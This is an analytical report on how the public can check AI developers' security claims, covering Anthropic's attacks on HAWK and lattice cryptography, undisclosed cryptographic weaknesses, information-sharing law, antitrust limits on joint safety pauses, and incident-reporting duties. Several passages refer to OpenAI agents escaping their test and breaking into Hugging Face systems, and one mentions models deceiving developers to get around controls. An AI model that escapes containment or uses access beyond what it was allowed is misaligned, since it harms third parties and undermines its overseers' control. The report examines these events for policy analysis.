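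The accusation comes from the company, and the detail about the outside organisation comes from the Journal's sources, so neither establishes what the researchers shared or why. What they shared matters because a developer like OpenAI holds other people's secrets, including flaws that software makers have not yet fixed. If staff could pass these to any group they considered responsible, nobody could safely report a flaw to the company. An employee who shared evidence that the company had misdescribed an accident would be doing something different, even if the same rule forbade both.

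OpenAI can reasonably enforce confidentiality and still lose credibility by doing so, because outsiders can't tell whether it has punished a breach of confidentiality or the raising of a safety concern. They see that it admits investigators on its own terms and dismisses people who allegedly shared information without its approval. It could reduce the suspicion by naming an independent body to which staff may take safety concerns and the confidential evidence for them without asking permission.

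### HAWK's designers withdraw their scheme

Mathematical findings are easier to check because the system under attack is public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anyone had been free to try to break it since 2022, and it had survived two rounds of expert review.

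Anthropic released code that lets anyone test the claim on HAWK-256, the smallest version. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code can generate fresh keys and attack them, so a sceptic can create a key that Anthropic has never seen and check whether the program recovers the secret part. Anthropic estimates that the attack reduces the work of recovering it from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

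| Version of HAWK | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Nobody can run the attack on the two larger versions, so a sceptic has to check the mathematics instead. HAWK's designers had time to do that. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, by qtonicquantum, reports that Anthropic showed them the attack in June, weeks before publishing it. They withdrew the scheme 17 hours after publication. The designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is better evidence than a friendly expert's endorsement would have been.

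Anthropic also limited its claim. It said the attack affected no system in use and did not extend to other signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general, the family of methods HAWK belongs to.

### The lattice papers and the size of a constant

Four months later, Anthropic had results on that wider family. Lattice cryptography is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to replace today's encryption and signatures before quantum computers can break them. Anthropic shared its findings with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, on 16 November and published them on 30 November. According to The Record, a computer could check the proofs line by line.

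A checked proof confirms that a theorem is true. It doesn't tell a bank whether to worry. The main result was an attack, for a quantum computer, that runs in quasi-polynomial time. This means that for certain problems the number of steps grows roughly like

n^(c · log n)

where n measures the size of each structured component and c is a constant. Cryptographers had believed that the work would grow much faster than this. But the theorem concerns growth, and the cost at any given size depends heavily on c. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. Taking logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, so the formula comes to 2⁶⁴ steps if c is 1 and 2¹⁰²⁴ if c is 16. (These values of c are for illustration, and the formula leaves out other factors.) The first would be alarming, and the second is far beyond any machine anybody can imagine.

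CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) supplied the missing judgement that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Older attacks need less computation, and even they are impractical. The new attack's advantage also depends on n growing, but the standards keep n fixed at 256 and add components to get stronger.

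The panel warns that it expects the attack to improve soon, and advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also found good news in the other papers, which strengthen the theory behind the less structured kind of lattice. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards, which it wrote. NIST has an interest in defending its own work, but its conclusion matches the panel's, and any cryptographer who disagrees can read the same papers.

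Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no improvement in ordinary, non-quantum attacks on the main lattice systems, which is harder to check. A failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough, and no proof can show how thorough it was. CIRG therefore asks AI developers to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. California's count of incidents raises the same issue, because outsiders can't interpret the cases a company publishes without knowing about the ones it left out.

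*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) took a calm view, which the evidence supported. Two days later, the American government issued a much more urgent warning about a different subject.

### The weaknesses nobody will describe

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its advisory, the agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office the same day, the NSA said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (reported in Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning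 Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Many readers connected the warning with the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the two were separate. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

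Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they were the source. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates they found the weaknesses.

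The public has to judge these claims by who is making them and what they do. Two competitors who found such weaknesses separately are more convincing than one. They are also acting on their own warning by replacing their systems' cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That takes money and staff time, so it is harder to fake than a statement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume it covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods behind most of today's public-key encryption.

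Whitehouse's confirmation adds less evidence than it seems to. His agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so his "valid" is a second opinion only if British experts checked the mathematics themselves. The Conficker group had worried that officials who read its research twice under different names would mistake it for two independent sources. Britain has also kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to convert their most important systems. To an outsider, Britain's actions therefore suggest less danger than the companies' actions do.

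*Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that this caused confusion, as the government denied an immediate threat while the NSA demanded immediate action. The two messages are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and people may need to start today even if the danger is years away. But security managers asking for next year's budget can't explain how large the danger is or which systems to convert first, and some will conclude that nobody really knows.

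### What outsiders could check

| Report | Who could check it | What they could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Victims, agencies and partners that Anthropic told | Not public | Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research | Hugging Face's own records; about 1,300 transcripts | A better explanation of the agents' motives; promised safeguards; a lawsuit |
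| HAWK | Anyone with the skill | The method and working code | The designers withdrew the scheme |
| Lattice results | CIRG first, then anyone with the skill | The papers and proofs | The standards stand, with advice to use them more cautiously |
| Unpublished weaknesses | The US government and those it or the companies briefed | Not public | A faster move to new cryptography |

Reproducible evidence did the most to replace trust. A cryptographer who thinks Anthropic exaggerates can run the HAWK code and get the same answer whatever the company's motives. Incidents can't be rerun, so the credibility of reports about them depends on what investigators can access. METR's visit worked for the questions it covered because the investigators saw raw transcripts instead of a summary, could ask for more when they found gaps, and published conclusions that differed from the first explanations.

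Admissions that hurt the company are stronger evidence than claims that flatter it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. If the company would make a flattering claim 80% of the time when it was true and 40% of the time when it was exaggerated, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate only to 67%. If the company would make a damaging admission 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the estimate to 97%.

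OpenAI's statement that its staff let a misbehaving test continue belongs in the second group. It deserves slightly less trust because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the facts might have come out anyway. An admission that a model was clever enough to escape deserves even less, because some customers will hear it as praise. Even when a company's admissions are credible, it may have left other things out.

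### When detail would help attackers

Companies have good reason to withhold some of the evidence that would make people believe them. If Anthropic had published the signs it used to recognise the spies in 2025, the spies could have changed their behaviour to avoid detection. An exact account of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face could have helped other attackers break in before the vulnerabilities were fixed.

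The danger depends mostly on how fast the people at risk can protect themselves. Nobody was using HAWK, so Anthropic could publish everything and the designers could end the risk by withdrawing the scheme. Hugging Face could close its holes within days and publish 23 pages soon afterwards. By contrast, organisations need years to replace the encryption inside their products, networks and archives, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Changing the encryption in 2027 does not protect a message copied in 2026, so a method for breaking the old systems will remain dangerous long after the last one is replaced.

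Other laboratories can learn from even a vague announcement that a search is worth the effort. The companies may be withholding the dates because those would also help a rival work out how capable a model has to be. But without the dates, nobody outside the companies can check their statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

The companies could give the public more evidence without revealing the method. They could publish a cryptographic hash of their findings, as Anthropic did for the flaws it found in April, so that people can later confirm what the companies knew and when. CIRG or a similar panel could read the work in confidence and state publicly how serious it is, which would give people an opinion from someone other than the finders or an intelligence agency. If the attack is already practical at some key size, an outside cryptographer could generate a key of that size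 and ask the companies to break it. Success would prove the claim without revealing the method, although attackers would learn from the choice of key which system to study.

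## Can legal protections and duties take the place of trust?

A law can make it safer for a company to share a warning, or penalize it for keeping quiet. Either way, the company does not have to trust the recipient. Since 2015 the United States has relied mainly on protecting companies that share. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require some companies to report.

### What the 2015 Act protects

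The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share technical information about threats with one another or with the federal government. Before it passed, a company that shared such information risked an antitrust investigation, a shareholder lawsuit or exposing its secrets to competitors, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). CNAS gives the example of the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which a financial industry sharing group knew about hours before the government did but did not directly report to government agencies. The example does not establish that legal fears were the reason.

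The Act covers cyber threat indicators and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks a known attack. It gives the following protections, set out in the U.S. Code.

| Risk to the company | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | Reports to the government normally have to go through a Homeland Security channel |
| Publication | Freedom-of-information laws do not apply; trade secrets keep their protection | Officials may still use the information against some crimes, such as fraud and spying |
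| Punishment by a regulator | Agencies may not use the information to regulate lawful activity | It may inform new cybersecurity rules |
| An antitrust claim | Companies may exchange indicators and help one another against threats | No protection for sharing prices, customer lists or future competitive plans |

The condition in the first row matters for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the Treasury manages. The president can designate another department's channel after notifying Congress, but not one run by the Pentagon or the NSA. A company's lawyers would therefore want to know which agency formally receives a Gold Eagle report before relying on the protection from lawsuits.

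Indicators sent through the Homeland Security channel also go automatically to six other parts of the government, including the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. While the Act reduces the legal harm a report can do to its sender, it also increases the number of people who see the report.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does nothing to prevent free riding. It creates no duty for companies to share threat indicators or act on those they receive, and it bars the government from withholding its own indicators from companies that contribute none. A federal agency could not legally adopt the Cyber Threat Alliance's rule that members who share too little lose access.

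Some people object that such protection rewards carelessness. AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity* says it can sound like "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning." But the protection covers only sharing or receiving the information, so a customer who loses money because of a badly made product can still sue over the product.

### Jailbreaks, copying and capabilities

Congress wrote the Act before today's AI models existed, and its text does not mention AI. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the Act covers AI-related information only if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. Homeland Security updated its guidance on the law in November 2025 and still did not mention AI, as CNAS points out. Companies therefore have to work out for themselves what the old definitions cover.

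A zero-day that a model finds in a browser clearly qualifies as an indicator, because the U.S. Code's *§ 1501. Definitions* (2020) counts a security vulnerability as one, however someone found it. (Congress has since moved the definitions to another section.) The addresses and habits of an attacker who uses a model to break into networks should qualify too.

It is harder to say whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator. An indicator can be "a method of defeating a security control", and the Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its data from unauthorised interference. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files defeats such a control. One that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent probably doesn't, since it threatens no computer system. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with hacking falls in between, because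 the model's refusal protects other people's computers rather than the one it runs on.

The Act's definition of "cybersecurity threat" also excludes anything that only violates a consumer service's terms of use. That could leave out much of the copying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to stop, since a copier may only ask a great many questions in breach of those terms. Michael Daniel, the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law should "absolutely" mention distillation attacks.

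A developer's finding about its own model has the weakest claim to protection under the Act. The Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system, but a warning such as "Our next model can write working exploits" describes a capability. If the warning included a release date, it could also count as future competitive planning, which the antitrust exemption doesn't cover. The Act therefore protects routine technical information better than the warnings developers have most reason to withhold.

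### Two lapses and a third deadline

The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress then extended them to the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill later extended them again, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). On 5 December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire in six days.

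Few people in Congress oppose the law itself, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, refuses to allow a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035. In July the House passed a defence bill with such a provision, but the Senate's version had failed a procedural vote a week earlier.

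The lapses accidentally tested whether companies need the law to share information. One legislative staffer had predicted that information flows would fall by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent. About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said sharing was "holding steady". He attributed this to the agency's reputation and its long-standing working relationships, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law. Seven months earlier, the CNAS article he co-wrote had predicted that sharing would decline sharply without the Act's protections.

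This suggests that established relationships can survive a short legal gap. Andersen had an interest in saying that his agency was coping, but he was also asking Congress for a ten-year renewal, so a report of falling numbers would have helped his case. Neither he nor Daniel gave figures. A six-week gap is a mild test, because companies could expect Congress to restore the law, and senators had proposed protecting them retroactively. Andersen worried about what would happen after the government shutdown, when his agency began longer conversations with suppliers.

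The uncertainty may do more to prevent new relationships than to harm existing ones. Daniel said it had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. An AI developer or hospital without trusted contacts has less reason to take a legal risk than a security firm that has exchanged indicators for ten years. In this respect, the law may be most useful before organisations have come to trust each other.

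People also disagree about whether the Act increased sharing. The Internet Governance Project argues that it did not, and cites the failure of Automated Indicator Sharing. CSIS's *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing* credits the same service with exchanging millions of indicators a year among more than 200 non-federal participants, and with helping the response to major attacks such as SolarWinds. By 2024 the service had only 87 non-federal participants.

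The service's record is a poor test of the legal protections, though. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that Homeland Security was already building the service under other powers before the Act passed, and might be able to keep it running without the Act. The protections also cover exchanges between companies that bypass government servers. Those exchanges may have grown while the federal service shrank, but nobody publishes a full count.

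### When does cooperation become collusion?

AI developers face an antitrust problem that banks exchanging malicious addresses do not. The safest response to a dangerous capability is sometimes to delay a product, but competitors that agree to delay their products look like a cartel.

Exchanging ordinary threat information carries little antitrust risk. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and quite different from prices, output or business plans. The 2015 Act turned much of this reassurance into law.

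*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines what else AI developers might do together. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports would probably be legal under this rule, but that an agreement to charge a minimum price for safer models would be illegal even if the developers meant to spend the money on safety.

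Agreements to pause are the hardest. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

- A developer that pauses by itself, without any agreement, runs little risk.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause together may be restricting output illegally.
- Developers that each hire the same auditor, and promise to stop when it reports that anyone's model has failed, have a better defence but still face a risk.
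- Developers that pause because a law requires it do not break antitrust law.

OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 was of the first kind, since the company announced the decision as its own. If OpenAI had agreed with Google that both would wait until software makers had fixed the flaws the two companies' models found, users might have been safer, but the companies would have taken on legal risk.

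That September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). On Felstead's analysis, the subscribers would need to show an actual agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same opinion and say so. But even a weak case costs money to defend and may make executives more careful about meeting their rivals.

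The companies disagree about how much protection they need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

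Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct, and it does not give a future cartel legal protection. But, as Felstead points out, it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration can drop it. Subscribers brought the September lawsuit, so favorable guidance would not have prevented it. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

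Congress could pass an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act. Felstead favours such an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Congress could also extend a 1993 law on joint research, under which courts apply the rule of reason and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case. That law does not cover restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

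The wording of an antitrust exemption matters as much as whether Congress passes one. A 2026 AI amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would withdraw antitrust immunity if the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission decided that companies were not acting reasonably and in good faith. This guards against abuse, but developers would still have to trust officials, because they could not be sure of their protection until those officials had judged their conduct.

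Companies probably need only guidance to exchange warnings, since the legal risk is already low. But a joint pause restricts output by design, so they would need an exemption or a legal order to feel safe joining one.

### What companies must report

Four recent laws require AI developers or software makers to report certain events. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices more generally, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026.

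| Law | What a company must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | New York State | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
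| EU AI Act and its code | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, a final report later |

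Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still meet the AI Act's vaguer deadline.

These duties would have applied unevenly to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length about whether OpenAI's agents met that test. The European code fits better because it specifically lists cyberattacks among the breaches a developer should report within five days.

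None of the four laws generally requires a developer to report a jailbreak that has not yet led to harm. Governments do receive some information about capabilities before an incident. Large developers must regularly send the state of California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the European code calls for a report on each of the most capable models. But these reports go to officials, not to rival developers or software maintainers.

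Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier AI, though Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. In 2022, Congress did pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule that would put that law into effect missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

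### Stores of unrepaired flaws

Laws that require companies to report flaws before fixing them create lists of unfixed flaws that attackers would like to steal. In October 2023 more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against an early version of the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rule. They warned that dozens of government bodies would hold a live list of unfixed flaws, that spies could misuse it, and that researchers might become less willing to report flaws. They wanted companies to report after a fix was available.

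The EU kept the 24-hour deadline. As in the original proposal, the rule covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the resulting list is much less dangerous than one containing every known flaw, which China's 48-hour rule could produce. At least one attacker already knows each flaw on the European list, and national response teams can delay passing on a report for security reasons. But a leak could still give many criminals access to a flaw that only one careful spy had known about.

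Compulsory security reports have been exposed to intruders before. In January 2024, hackers used a flaw in a widely used remote-access product to get into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that anything had been taken, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have taken data. The law had required plants to submit the assessments even if they doubted CISA's ability to protect them.

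### Does compulsion produce useful reports?

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that it covers companies that would otherwise receive warnings without sharing their own. The conflicting counts of OpenAI's incidents may not be comparable. If the duty also made every developer use one legal definition, outsiders could compare companies and see whether the problem was growing. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, without naming the companies.

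Reporting to a state does not end free riding, however. Each developer contributes, but its rivals learn nothing until officials share the lesson. The Frontier Model Forum adds that broad definitions can bury the important reports, and that short deadlines can make reports unreliable if companies have to explain a cause before they have found it. The Forum's members have a stake in these rules because they would have to file the reports, but experience with data breaches partly supports both points. Soon after the EU's 72-hour rule for reporting breaches of personal data took effect in 2018, Britain's data regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third concerned breaches that did not need reporting.

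Breach laws have still done some good. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after they began requiring companies to tell customers about breaches. They estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. A customer can cancel a card after receiving even a letter with little detail, but a maintainer or rival laboratory needs a more detailed report to learn what went wrong.

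Lawyers often prevent anyone from writing down the details of a breach. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a breach so that its findings stay confidential in court. Some tell the investigators not to write a full report, or limit who inside the company can read it. The company then learns less from the breach and has less to share with others.

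These lawyers were responding mainly to the threat of lawsuits, so a reporting duty may work better if it comes with protection. Under the 2022 law on infrastructure incidents, which combines the two, nobody may use a company's report as evidence against it in court. If a company fails to report, officials may subpoena it and pass what they obtain to prosecutors and regulators. Until the delayed rule takes effect, nobody can tell whether this combination produces fuller reports.

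A duty to report also needs a realistic chance of catching those who ignore it. Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident would cost a developer $200,000 in legal fees and lost business. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer that cared only about money would report if it saw more than a 20% chance that the state would find out. If reporting would cost $5 million, the fine alone would never be enough. The risk of lawsuits and bad publicity after a cover-up gives developers more reason to report, and so does the risk that employees will speak up. SB 53 protects certain employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues responsible for handling them, but not those who take them to an outside safety group.

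### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

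The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards and publishes warnings. The FAA waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents, or for a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

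This system works alongside compulsory reporting. Operators must notify federal investigators immediately of an accident, and the investigators can demand records and publish their findings. The confidential system collects reports of near misses that investigators would not otherwise hear about. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a mistake is, only that it is possible, which is what TWA's pilots had needed to know.

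OpenAI's staff saw similar early warnings in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A confidential channel could have let an engineer describe what had happened without identifying the company. Another laboratory might then have checked its own tests.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An attacker gains little from reading about a misunderstood descent, but an account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the escape. Removing a pilot's name from a report leaves thousands of possible authors, whereas there are so few frontier developers that some technical details could identify the company. Analysts can also recognise patterns in aviation because many flights are similar, while an AI accident may have no close match.

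The FAA's offer of immunity works partly because pilots expect someone to notice their mistakes. Air traffic controllers watch them on radar, so a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has good reason to report it first. An engineer whose agents misbehave on the company's own computers may reasonably expect nobody outside to find out. The FAA's offer also protects an individual's licence, whereas an AI company would want protection for itself. If a state waived every penalty, it could excuse a company for repeatedly ignoring known dangers. A scheme closer to the FAA's would protect the engineer who reports, and protect the company only if it had not acted recklessly.

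AI developers would also need a body like NASA that has the skill to understand the reports and no power to punish. CAISI has the skill and is not a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the controls that shut down Fable 5. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon is further from the government's enforcers and has decades of experience with confidential reports, but Moussouris thinks it already has too few analysts for Gold Eagle.
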